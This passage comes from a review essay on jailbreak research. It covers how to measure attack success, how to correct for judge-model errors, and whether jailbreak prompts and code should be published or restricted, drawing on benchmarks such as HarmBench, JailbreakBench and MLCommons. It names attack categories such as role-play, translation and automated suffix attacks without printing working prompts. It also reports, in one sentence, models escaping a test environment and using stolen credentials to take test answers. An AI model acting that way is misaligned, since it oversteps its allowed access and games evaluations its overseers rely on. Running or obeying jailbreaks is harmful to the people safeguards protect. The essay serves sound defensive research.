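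For the per-seed rate, n is the number of seed prompts, even if the researcher made twenty attempts on each, because repeated attempts on one seed prompt add little information about the others. Near-duplicate prompts reduce the effective sample size further. The interval is also calculated as if the judge were always right.

### Allowing for the judge's mistakes

A judge can call a harmless response harmful (a *false positive*) or miss a harmful one. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses that it catches. Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both use the same relationship between the observed and true rates:

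observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and an 8% false-positive rate flags 20% of responses as harmful. Then 0.20 = 0.90t + 0.08(1 − t), where t is the true rate, so t = 0.12 / 0.82, or about 15%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 146 were harmful. The judge correctly flagged 132 of them and wrongly flagged 68 of the other 854, so about a third of the 200 reported successes were false positives.

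*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the reported rate differently, multiplying it by the share of flagged responses that people agree are harmful. In this example that gives 13%, because it removes the 68 false positives but doesn't add the 14 harmful responses the judge missed.

False positives accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, with independent errors, and scores 50 responses per seed prompt, about 39.5% of seed prompts will appear to succeed even if every response is harmless. The same problem affects any count of requests for which an attack succeeds under at least one of 36 settings. Researchers should therefore either correct the per-attempt rate or measure the judge's errors over the whole procedure that produces the per-seed rate.

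A judge may also make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each produce harmful responses half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. Most of its errors on the first model are harmless responses labeled harmful, while most on the second are harmful responses labeled harmless, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Researchers need to measure the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack.

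Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. This is a sensible minimum, but if only 15 of the 100 are harmful, the estimate of the judge's sensitivity is based on those 15. The sample also has to include responses that the judge labelled harmless, or the researcher won't find the harmful ones it missed.

### How reliable the judges are

Early studies often counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that existing evaluation methods greatly overstated success compared with human judgement, partly because jailbreaks often reduce a model's capability, which left many replies useless. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, scores a refusal as 0. It rates any other reply from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it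 is, then averages the two ratings and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.

The gap between judges can still be very large. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into less common languages, and judged the responses both with a list of refusal phrases and with a model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. The list gave a success rate of 96.0% and the model gave 2.7%. Of 50 responses they read from one target, 31 only translated the request back into English. Differences in strictness alone don't explain the disagreement between judges, because a third judge, a trained classifier, gave the translation attacks a higher rate than the StrongREJECT instructions did (62.7%) but gave the fictional-scenario attack a lower one (zero, compared with 37.3%).

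Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how reliable jailbreak judges are. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels on two datasets. StrongREJECT matched the human labels for 89.5% of responses in one and 93.0% in the other. The best judge, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately. It reached 92.3% and 95.2%, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. JADES's developers made the first dataset, but JADES also had the highest agreement on the second. By contrast, *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels and found that judges did little better than chance.

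The difference probably comes mostly from which responses people labelled. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only responses that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals. By its counts, people rated 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. The labellers also used a fairly broad definition of harmful, which included attempts to help even if the instructions would not have worked.

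"Little better than chance" therefore poorly describes how judges handle an ordinary mix of responses. The result is still worrying, because an attack success rate is calculated from the responses that judges flag. In one comparison, an attack that samples many variations of each prompt looked strongest before correction and weakest after it. Even in Mu's more favourable study, the JailbreakBench judge was right about 85.5% of responses in the second dataset, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were harmful.

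Adding more judges is an obvious but limited remedy, because judges can agree and still be wrong. In ADVERSA, Owiredu-Ashley had three models score every response from 1 to 5 and counted a jailbreak only if at least two gave it a 4 or 5. All three agreed on all four jailbreaks. They disagreed mostly about whether a reply was a flat refusal or a softer one, which did not affect the success rate. However, the study had no human labels, so the agreement does not show that the judges were accurate. The judges were also the three models under test, so each scored its own answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did have human labels, and found some requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

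LLM judges may share weaknesses because they react to similar features of the text. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judge models and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences about which source was safer by up to 98%. Combining judges reduced the problem but didn't remove it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that translating or paraphrasing a response without altering its meaning can also change a judge's verdict.

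A judge can also give different verdicts on the same jailbreak. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, collected ten verdicts on each jailbreak and counted it as a success only if all ten were "harmful". Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. The difference disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so the judge's randomness was the cause. When all ten verdicts had to be "harmful", raising the judge's temperature from zero to one cut one attack's success rate from 86% to 32%.

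These figures are approximate, since at least some of the tests used only ten prompts. Requiring ten out of ten is strict, because a response that the judge flags 90% of the time would meet it only about 35% of the time. Setting the judge's temperature to zero takes less compute and makes the verdicts almost perfectly repeatable, though not necessarily correct.

Rankings of models may depend less on the choice of judge than attack success rates do. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* compared a keyword judge with a language-model judge across 79 models. The keyword judge gave higher rates, but the two judges ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 means identical order). Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that Vicuna was the most vulnerable of their three models under every judge, even though the ranking of attacks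 changed completely. Comparing models with similar rates is still risky. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges on more than five million responses and found that the gap between the judges varied by model and reached 24%.

### Checklists

A repository should contain:

- the code, its version number and the other software it needs
- the exact model version, access route, test dates, system prompt, decoding settings and random seeds for each run
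- the judge's version, instructions, settings and threshold for harm
- a log of every attempt, including refusals, errors and retries, with the ID of its seed prompt
- the script that calculates the reported rates from the log
- harmless requests, a stand-in model and the scores they should produce
- a list of anything withheld, with the reason and a contact for access requests

A write-up should state:

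- the threat model and what counts as success
- the number of seed prompts, their source and how many are near-duplicates
- the attempts allowed per seed prompt, the stopping rule and the cost in model calls, computing time and money
- the success rate per attempt and per seed prompt, with intervals
- the same rates for plain requests with the same number of attempts
- the results for every attack setting tested, including the ones that failed
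- the judge's error rates against human labels, for each model and attack, and the corrected success rate
- what the researchers withheld and why, and when they told the affected developers

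## The case for publishing prompts and code openly

Some researchers think jailbreak prompts and attack code should be available to everyone. They argue that a result nobody can repeat isn't science, that attackers already have the methods, that defenders need real attacks to work with, and that secrecy leaves the research to a few large companies. This position developed around three releases in 2023 and 2024.

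### From AdvBench to JailbreakBench

Until 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented software that generated them automatically. The software developed its prompts on small open-weight models, but they often worked on commercial models too. They succeeded on up to 84% of test requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though on only 2.1% of those to Claude. Zou and colleagues put the attack code and the AdvBench requests on GitHub.

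"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" argues that it was important "to disclose this research in full" because the technique was simple, similar ones had already appeared, and any dedicated team would have found it eventually. Handwritten jailbreaks were circulating widely, so the researchers judged the extra harm to be small "for the time being". They told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and expected the examples in the paper to stop working. They also avoided quoting full attack prompts in the main text, although the appendix prints complete transcripts that include some of them.

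Other groups soon published attacks of their own, but nobody could say which worked best. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found at least nine different test setups in ten papers. The papers hadn't standardised the length of the model's reply, which could change the success rate by up to 30%. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ran 18 attacks against 33 models and defences under the same conditions. Every attack did badly against at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Larger models were no harder to break than smaller ones from the same family. A comparison like this needs working code for every attack. Mazeika and colleagues published their code along with 510 requests, and released the attack prompts later that month.

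Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) complained in *JailbreakBench* that many jailbreak studies were impossible to repeat because researchers withheld the attack prompts, kept their code closed, or tested commercial models that kept changing. Websites where the public collected jailbreaks had also gone offline. *JailbreakBench* therefore provides a public archive of each attack's prompts, settings and number of queries, along with the model's responses and the judge's verdicts. The archive covers 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which helps to expose a defence that refuses everything.

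To submit an attack to JailbreakBench, researchers run their prompts through its software and upload the results with the threat model and settings. JailbreakBench accepts any kind of attack and any settings, but recommends including prompts for two open-weight models, Vicuna and Llama 2, so that new attacks can be compared with old ones. Attacks and defences may not use the benchmark's own judge, because they could exploit its mistakes. The maintainers may read the submissions and flag any with many false positives, which they could not do if researchers sent only a success rate. They also flag defences that make a model refuse more than 90% of the harmless requests.

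Chao and colleagues shared their artefacts and results with leading AI companies before the release. They also gave three reasons for thinking it ethical:

- The code for most attacks was already public, so malicious users could generate their own prompts.
- Search engines could find most of the information that the harmful requests asked for.
- Developers could train models on the archived jailbreaks to make them safer.

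The point about search engines is weaker than it looks. Mazeika and colleagues searched Google for 20 random requests from AdvBench and found the requested information for half. They found none for 20 HarmBench requests that came with specific background material, such as details about a particular person. The argument also covers only the archived requests, and attackers can adapt some of the attack prompts to other requests.

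### Repeating results and building defences

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, base their case for reproducible research on the history of image recognition. About a decade earlier, researchers had discovered that tiny changes to a picture could make a model misidentify it, and many proposed defences. Other researchers later broke most of these, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defence came out. The inventors had tested their defences badly. If inventors often overrate their own defences, others need working attacks to test them, which is probably the best scientific argument for releasing attack code.

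Schwinn and colleagues also appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. The principle supports openness about attacks less directly, because someone could accept it, publish every detail of a safety classifier, and still withhold the prompts that defeat it.

Publishing everything also can't keep a commercial model from changing. In JailbreakBench's main results, the attack from Zou and colleagues worked on 47% of the requests to GPT-3.5. When Chao and colleagues tested OpenAI's models on 5 June 2024, after releasing the artefacts, it worked on only about 5%. They attributed the drop to safety patches, but the companies had also received the artefacts privately, so it isn't clear that publication prompted the patches. The archive still contains the old model's responses, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment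 on that model.

Researchers can repeat an experiment on Vicuna because they can keep a copy of the model. Schwinn and colleagues therefore want academics to prioritize reproducible work on open models over record success rates against commercial ones. However, this makes the scientific case for releasing an attack strongest for open-weight models, where Maple and colleagues see the most danger.

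The archive has helped people who build and test defences. Within two months of JailbreakBench's preliminary release, Google's Gemini 1.5 team was using its set of requests. Chao and colleagues replayed archived prompts against several defences. A filter that blocks unnatural-looking text cut the success rate of Zou and colleagues' attack on Vicuna from 80% to 3%, but another attack, which uses a language model to write its prompts, stayed at 69%. Chao and colleagues warn that replaying old prompts gives only a lower limit on how often a defence fails, because a determined attacker would adapt to it. Properly testing a defence against adapted attacks usually requires the attack code.

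Training a defence can require the code too. An earlier group had trained a model on a fixed list of harmful prompts, with disappointing results. Mazeika and colleagues instead ran Zou and colleagues' attack throughout training to keep generating new attack prompts. The attack succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 30.2% against Llama 2 13B, one of the most robust models they tested. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike the one used in training, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest training on several different attacks. This is decent evidence that defenders need code for a variety of attacks, but not that the code has to be public, since a developer could train just as well on code shared privately.

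Advocates of open publication argue that private sharing reaches only the people someone thought to include. Large companies can hire testers, study what their own users try, and receive private reports of flaws, whereas a university group relies mostly on what others publish. If jailbreaks circulated only among developers, outsiders would largely have to take the developers' word for how safe their models were. Outsiders also have less money for testing. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) employed experienced testers to break four defences by hand, allowing each tester up to half an hour per request. They point out that such work is rare on a large scale outside industry because it is so expensive.

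### Degrees of openness

Li and colleagues, who mostly worked at the data company Scale AI, compiled the successful conversations into MHJ, a dataset of 2,912 prompts from 537 jailbreaks. Against three of the defences, the testers' success rates were about 20 to 65 percentage points higher than those of six automated attacks combined, although the testers had the advantage of several turns of conversation. The dataset therefore contains attacks that academics would have struggled to produce themselves.

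Two later releases published different material. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from FAR.AI, contains questions about weapons. 0DIN, an AI security project at Mozilla, publishes a weekly file of jailbreaks (Thal, 2026, *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective*).

| Release | Published | Withheld or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench and its attack (Zou and colleagues) | Requests, attack code, some complete transcripts | Most full attack prompts, the most dangerous passages of some responses |
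| HarmBench (Mazeika and colleagues) | Requests, attack code, attack prompts | Details that might help an attacker, copyrighted texts (replaced by digital fingerprints) |
| JailbreakBench (Chao and colleagues) | Requests, attack prompts, responses, verdicts | Nothing in the archive, but submissions need not include attack code |
| MHJ (Li and colleagues) | Examples, descriptions of tactics | Full set of prompts (by application only), all responses, many prompts about biology, chemistry and hacking |
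| ClearHarm (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Questions | No attack prompts or answers in the dataset |
| 0DIN (Thal) | Summaries of most jailbreaks, full prompts and responses for a few | Full prompts and responses for the rest |

Scale AI describes MHJ as public, but access to the full set is gated. The conditions are fairly light: users must apply through Hugging Face and use the data only for non-commercial research. Li and colleagues consulted lawyers about what to remove, partly to comply with American export controls. They left in the testers' prompts, their notes on what they had tried and the time each jailbreak took.

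Scale AI's reviewers and a judge model confirmed that the jailbreaks tested on HarmBench requests had worked. Without the model's responses, a reader who doubts a verdict would have to resend the prompts to the same model and hope for a similar answer. This is possible for the three open-source defences, but the fourth was closed.

ClearHarm has 179 questions about malicious code and biological, chemical, nuclear and conventional weapons. Hollinsworth and colleagues wanted questions that every developer would agree a model should refuse. Many existing datasets include requests that some developers allow, or that become acceptable after a small change. A jailbreak that rewrites such a request can appear to succeed when it has only made the request harmless.

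The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the ClearHarm questions, so an attacker could probably get similar ones from a chatbot in a few minutes. Publishing them therefore helps attackers very little, even though the questions are about harmful subjects. Adam Gleave, who helped to create the dataset, wants developers to hear about jailbreaks before the public does. Publishing ClearHarm is consistent with that view because it contains only seed prompts, not jailbreaks.

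Some large companies also maintain open testing tools, including Microsoft's PyRIT, a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems, and Nvidia's Garak, which scans language models for vulnerabilities. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that both companies contributed their tools to the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group formed in July 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined by early August, so large companies don't all take the same side on openness. Tools like these help a business with no researchers of its own, such as a bakery, test its chatbot, but they also make attacks easier for people who have no researchers.

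### The objection to packaging

Someone who wants to use a jailbreak from a paper has to find the paper, understand it, and write or repair the code. A toolkit that collects many attacks removes most of that work. Zou and colleagues argued that any dedicated team could discover their technique, but such a team would probably manage without a toolkit. Toolkits give the most help to people who would otherwise have given up.

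In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present a system of AI agents that reads a paper about a jailbreak and writes a working version of the attack, in 28 minutes on average. It reproduced 30 attacks, with success rates that differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points. They accept that the system may lower the barrier to misuse by making known attacks easier to run at scale, and they call for responsible release practices. They have also put their code online.

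Supporters of open release reply that toolkits contain what attackers can already find, and save defenders as much work as they save attackers. A developer can test a new model against 30 attacks without spending months rebuilding them. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, agents had no usable code for eight of the attacks and worked from the papers alone, yet their versions' success rates averaged only about 4.5 percentage points below the published ones. If a description is often enough to rebuild an attack, a researcher who publishes the method but withholds the code may delay an attacker by less than an hour.

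This reply also weakens the case for publishing code, since other researchers can rebuild the attack from the description too, although the original code still helps. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks, the average success rate was 66.5% from the papers alone and 86.3% with the code. They chose these attacks partly because the system had done unusually well on them, so the gap may be larger than normal. It ranged from about 5 percentage points for simple attacks to almost 49 for a complicated one. Withholding code therefore probably matters most for complicated attacks, where it hinders both attackers and other researchers.

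Another weakness of the claim that each release adds little harm is that the total can still grow considerably. In 2023, Zou and colleagues pointed to the handwritten jailbreaks already in circulation. In 2024, Chao and colleagues pointed to the attack code already online, which by then included Zou and colleagues' own. Later that year, Li and colleagues cited the same reasoning and pointed to other datasets of handwritten jailbreaks. Each comparison may have been correct, but every release added to the public material that the next group could cite.

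Zou and colleagues also limited their claim to the models of the time, and expected the risks to grow as AI systems began to act on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, then used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take test answers from Hugging Face's servers, according to SiliconANGLE. The models did this without a jailbreak, but someone who jailbroke such a model might get a working intrusion, whereas a jailbreak in 2023 would have produced text. The argument that attackers gain little from a release therefore needs new evidence for models like these, but the argument from reproducibility is as strong as it was in 2023.

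## The case for withholding or restricting attack details

People who would withhold attack details can accept that scientific results need checking and that defenders need real attacks to test against. They argue that a researcher could publish a study's method and results, which provide most of the benefit, and withhold the working prompts and code, which pose most of the danger.

They also argue from the fact that publication is irreversible. Suppose the bakery researcher has a prompt that defeats today's chatbot, and the bakery will replace it in the spring with a model that can pay suppliers. If the researcher waits and the prompt turns out to be useless on the new model, other researchers have lost a few months with it. If the researcher publishes now and the prompt works on the new model, strangers can spend the bakery's money. It makes sense to wait when better information is coming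 and waiting is cheap. (It isn't always cheap, since another company may need the prompt to find the same weakness in its own product.)

Maple and colleagues judged each part of the MLCommons benchmark by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. The typical person who downloads a jailbreak dataset is probably a student or an engineer who does no harm. Calculating the average harm would require knowing how likely it is that a rare user wants to hurt a great many people, which nobody can estimate well. Judging by the worst case avoids that estimate, but withholding has a worst case too, such as a hospital relying on a model before any outsider has found its weakness. The judgment also depends heavily on what counts as realistic, because people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any dataset.

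*Jailbreak Foundry* used AI agents to rebuild attacks from papers alone, which casts doubt on the claim that researchers can publish a method without a working attack. But a jailbreak study has both a method for attacking models and a method for measuring the results, which includes how the researchers chose requests, judged answers and calculated rates. A benchmark's scientific value lies mostly in its measurement method, and nobody can rebuild an attack from a scoring rubric. The two methods are much harder to separate when a paper's whole contribution is a new attack.

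The best-known precedent is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but held back the largest version, the training data and the training code. It feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students at Brown University had built and released a model of the same size.

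Both sides can use this history. OpenAI gained some months to look for misuse, but the restriction stopped working once people with enough computing power took an interest. An attack prompt has no smaller version to release first as a test, so researchers who restrict attacks usually share them in stages, starting with a few people they trust.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons has withheld its attack prompts from the start. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) presented a draft version that also kept the tested models anonymous. MLCommons said it kept the exact attacks private "following cybersecurity norms", although security researchers never settled on a single norm. MLCommons (2026) then published a classification of attacks by how they work, and version 1.0, in October 2026, named the models in its results.

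Version 1.0 tests eight open-weight models, three with up to 31 billion parameters and five larger. Maple and colleagues chose the most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face that met their criteria, with at most one per company in each size group. These rules left little room to pick convenient targets. They initially chose ten models but dropped two when the company hosting them changed its service.

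The 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards, come from a public set of about 12,000. To qualify, a prompt had to draw an unsafe response from at least two of twelve trial models. Maple and colleagues then favoured prompts that most of the trial models had handled safely, since an attack can only break a safeguard that exists. Two people made the final selection. This is a sensible way to choose prompts for testing attacks, but the sample isn't random, so the results don't show how often models give unsafe responses in general.

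Each model received the plain prompts and versions rewritten by twelve attacks in eight broad categories. MLCommons took all the attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. The results leave out one attack because of a problem with the judge.

The main measure is the *Resilience Gap*:

Resilience Gap = safe-response rate on plain prompts − safe-response rate under attack

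Unsafe responses rose by 7.57 percentage points overall, from 11.08% to 18.65%, but this average describes neither size group well. The three smaller models had a mean rise of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero.

The gap also varied by hazard. Under attack, unsafe responses about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and those about indiscriminate weapons from 3.65% to 17.85%. Models had refused these requests most reliably without an attack, so the attacks had the most refusals to overcome. For sexual content, the rate fell slightly, from 20.31% to 17.67%. Some of these figures rest on very few unsafe responses. The 1.56% figure represents 3 of 192 responses, from 24 prompts given to each of eight models.

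### What MLCommons publishes

| Material | Available to everyone | Available only to authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each model | Name, overall grade, Resilience Gap | Results by hazard and by category of attack |
| Results across all models | Averages by hazard and by category of attack | The records behind them |
| Attacks | The classification, general descriptions | Which attacks MLCommons used, their settings and code |
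| Prompts | How MLCommons chose the seed prompts | Attack prompts, and which attack went with which seed prompt |
| Responses | Percentages only | Full responses, human labels, scores |
| Judge | Stages, scoring rubric, rules for deciding what is unsafe, error rates | The models inside it, their instructions, decoding procedures, thresholds, rules for combining verdicts |

Maple and colleagues describe the attack material and detailed results for each model as "withheld", and the judge's configuration as retained for authorised review. The two categories differ little in practice, because MLCommons keeps the complete evidence and says authorised auditors and researchers can see it under controlled conditions.

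There are two reasons to withhold the names of attacks that other people have already published. First, developers could train their models against a known list. Second, anyone who obtained the full set from MLCommons would get attacks that were already tuned, which are more useful than the original papers. MLCommons tried each attack in a range of documented settings on about 15 spare prompts and three models, and kept the settings that succeeded most often.

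The public results give attackers some information. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap a request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time, while several other categories stayed below 15%. This probably helps attackers only a little, since earlier research had already found role-play and template attacks effective.

### Different rules for different hazards

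For each hazard, Maple and colleagues considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, and whether the content has any lawful use. They also considered how capable the likely attackers are and whether they lack information or materials, since published instructions help only attackers who have the materials but lack the information.

Indiscriminate weapons received close scrutiny because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and hard to contain, and because a lack of specialised knowledge is a large part of what stops people from causing them. Maple and colleagues expect never to publish weapons results in more detail than an average across all the models.

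MLCommons gave child sexual exploitation equal scrutiny because the content has no lawful purpose. Child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse, so MLCommons expects to publish them in future. It has the opposite plan for the other hazard that worried it most, and the plans differ largely because of who could use the results.

Gray Swan has made a different choice about weapons. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test items private but publishes chemical and biological results for each of 54 models. In November 2026, for example, it put the chance of a single attempt breaking the chemical-weapons safeguards at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures help buyers compare the models' safety and also show attackers which model is easier to break. Google and OpenAI can strengthen a model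 that they host, but all eight models in the MLCommons benchmark are open-weight, so attackers could use a list of the weakest for as long as copies of those models survive.

MLCommons also adopted a member organisation's suggestion to publish a model's results for a particular hazard only with margins of error, because results this sensitive must be accurate. Version 1.0 does not meet this requirement for any hazard.

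One limitation is the small number of seed prompts. If a model gave one unsafe response to the 24 plain prompts about weapons, the observed rate would be about 4%, but the 95% Wilson interval would run from roughly 0.7% to 20%. Running eleven attacks on the same 24 prompts produces more responses but gives little evidence of how the model would handle other requests.

The second is the judge, which has a higher error rate than MLCommons considers acceptable and returns only "violating" or "non-violating", without a confidence score. A margin based only on the number of prompts would leave out the judge's errors and be too narrow. Withholding results that lack a reliable margin is a good rule, but MLCommons doesn't apply it to the averages by hazard, which come from the same judge and appear without margins. The obstacle should also be temporary, since Maple and colleagues plan to publish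 more detailed results for each model, except on weapons, once they can measure the uncertainty.

The developers had little say in this. MLCommons gave them 14 days' notice. They could have declined publication only if a model's licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

MLCommons has also addressed disclosure outside its own benchmark. In June 2026 it published a statement, *The patch model is breaking*, which Maple and colleagues cite for the warning that findings meant for developers can also show adversaries which systems are vulnerable and which kinds of attack work. MLCommons then took part in a joint contribution on responsible disclosure to ISO/IEC 42119-8, part of an international series of standards on testing AI. MLCommons reports that two standards in the series already refer to its benchmarks, so its views may have some influence there. But the committee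 doesn't have to accept the contribution.

### Ways to release part of a study

A researcher working alone can do much of what MLCommons does. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) classified 41 ways systems built on language models can go wrong and tested most of them on three commercial models and one local model. Some of the responses looked like working plans or code for harmful tasks. Schwarz redacted these before publication, replacing details such as file locations and system commands with neutral placeholders but keeping the order of the steps.

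Suppose a model gives out a cake recipe it was told to refuse. A redacted version could keep the list of ingredients and the baking steps but blank out every quantity and temperature. Readers could see that the model had disobeyed, but a novice couldn't bake the cake. An experienced baker could probably fill in the blanks, so redaction works best when the missing details are the hard part. Redaction also makes the judge's verdict harder to check, because readers can't tell whether the hidden quantities were right.

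Schwarz also divided the material into public and restricted artefact sets. The public set contains the test procedure, cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules, summary figures and notes on the redactions. The restricted set contains the full transcripts, which only the affected companies and peer reviewers can get, in confidence. Academics who simply want to repeat the work cannot get them.

*Gated downloads* let a wider group apply. Anyone can read the dataset's description, but applicants must give their name and purpose and accept the terms before downloading the files. The host may approve everyone automatically or read each application. Li and colleagues use a fairly light gate for MHJ, their collection of human-written jailbreaks, and Young and Moody restrict the text of their malicious-code prompts in a similar way.

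*Release on request* needs only an email address, but access depends on one person continuing to answer messages. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the prompts used in ADVERSA but invites researchers who want to repeat the study to ask for them. Summaries of the two withheld objectives are available on request to "verified AI safety researchers", with no explanation of how researchers are verified.

Schwarz and Owiredu-Ashley also treated developers differently. Schwarz contacted the affected companies about each failure and offered them unredacted records. Owiredu-Ashley told none of them before publication, reasoning that the general approaches were already well known, yet withheld the exact wording. Owiredu-Ashley's two decisions are compatible but in tension, because if the wording helps an attacker, it probably also helps a developer who needs examples to train against.

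A *cryptographic commitment* deals with a different problem, which is that a researcher could quietly change restricted material before anyone inspects it. It uses the same kind of calculation as a checksum:

1. The researcher puts the restricted files into one archive and adds a long random string.
2. A program called a hash function turns the archive into a short fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly reconstruct the archive from its fingerprint or make another archive that matches it.
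3. The researcher publishes the fingerprint with the paper, somewhere that records the date, and keeps the archive private.
4. Months later, an auditor receives the archive, runs the same program and compares the result with the published fingerprint. If they match, nobody has altered the archive since that date.

The random string prevents outsiders from guessing the archive's contents, because they would have to guess the string too. Without it, if the archive held only one short prompt, an outsider could calculate fingerprints for thousands of likely prompts until one matched.

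A researcher can also publish a separate fingerprint (hash) for each record, with its own random string, so that an auditor can check a few records without receiving the rest. Goel and colleagues recommend something similar for auditors. Their minimum set of evidence includes a register of hashes and a log of prompts, responses, times, model versions and attack settings.

A matching fingerprint shows that the archive has not changed since the fingerprint was made, but the researcher could have invented the contents or left out failed runs beforehand. A fingerprint made after a critic has asked questions is also weak evidence. Schwarz offers the fingerprint only to reviewers and affected companies. Publishing it would let everyone else confirm later that the reviewers had seen the original material, without revealing anything about the attacks.

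### Who gets access

Maple and colleagues would share restricted evidence with "authorised auditors" and "trusted researchers", but don't say how someone would qualify as either. The easiest test is whether an applicant works for a university or a known company. Schwarz and Owiredu-Ashley both describe themselves as independent researchers, so this test would have excluded both. Checking applicants' published work instead would favour those who already have a record, and asking about their intentions mainly rewards those who write good answers.

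Access can also come with conditions that reduce its value. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that researchers who report jailbreaks to developers face confidentiality agreements that prevent them from publishing what they find. If a benchmark's auditors had to sign similar agreements, they could discover a serious error and be unable to tell anyone. An agreement could instead forbid auditors to reveal the attacks but let them publish their conclusions.

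Gated access also can't control a file after someone has downloaded it. The terms bind only the person who accepted them, not a stranger who later finds a copy. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If, for illustration, each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred. Giving more reviewers access would therefore make the benchmark's results more credible but also make its attacks more likely to leak.

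Maintainers can put a different marker string in each recipient's copy to trace leaks to their source. This may deter careless sharing, but it can't undo a leak, and a recipient who finds the string can delete it. It is safer for researchers to send their analysis code to the maintainers, who run it on the restricted data and return only the results, so the researchers never hold a copy of the data. However, the researchers have to trust that the maintainers ran the code on the real data. A published fingerprint of the data would help with this.

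### Who checks the gatekeeper

Maple and colleagues say that verification should rely on retained evidence and independent review, but the only review of the attack code they mention came from an MLCommons member organisation. One of their co-authors works at Google DeepMind, and two of the eight models are from Google. People with no connection to MLCommons or its members therefore still have to take much on trust, though none of this suggests that anyone behaved improperly.

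MLCommons disclosed at least one mistake that outsiders could hardly have found. Its rules exclude any model that helped create the attacks, but after the tests it discovered that one attack had used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, which was also among the eight models tested. MLCommons had also used that model to choose the attack settings, so the results may overstate the model's vulnerability.

Maple and colleagues calculated how much the overlapping attack could affect the unsafe rate. Suppose eleven attacks each supply an equal share of the responses, and the overall unsafe rate is R. In the worst case, the overlapping attack succeeded every time, so the rate for the other ten would be (11R − 1) / 10, which is (1 − R) / 10 below R. If R were 40%, removing the attack would lower the rate by at most 6 percentage points. They report that the correction would not change the model's grade. MLCommons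 doesn't reveal which attack it was or how often it worked, so readers can follow the reasoning but can't calculate the actual effect.

Maple and colleagues report that the judge wrongly flags 37.9% of safe responses and misses 16.4% of unsafe ones. At those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any large set of responses, even if all of them were safe. But it flagged only 18.65% of the responses under attack, and even fewer of the responses to plain prompts, so the published error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole.

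The most likely explanation is that MLCommons measured the errors on more difficult material. It used 859 responses to attacks on only 15 seed prompts, and one person labelled most of them. The benchmark may include many more flat refusals, which are easy to judge. If so, the headline results could be much more accurate than the error rates suggest, but nobody can correct them without labelling a fresh sample of the restricted responses. In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue that assessing an evaluation's validity requires evidence about individual test items. The uncertainty about the judge supports their argument, but an auditor with access to the restricted records could probably resolve it without publishing any attacks.

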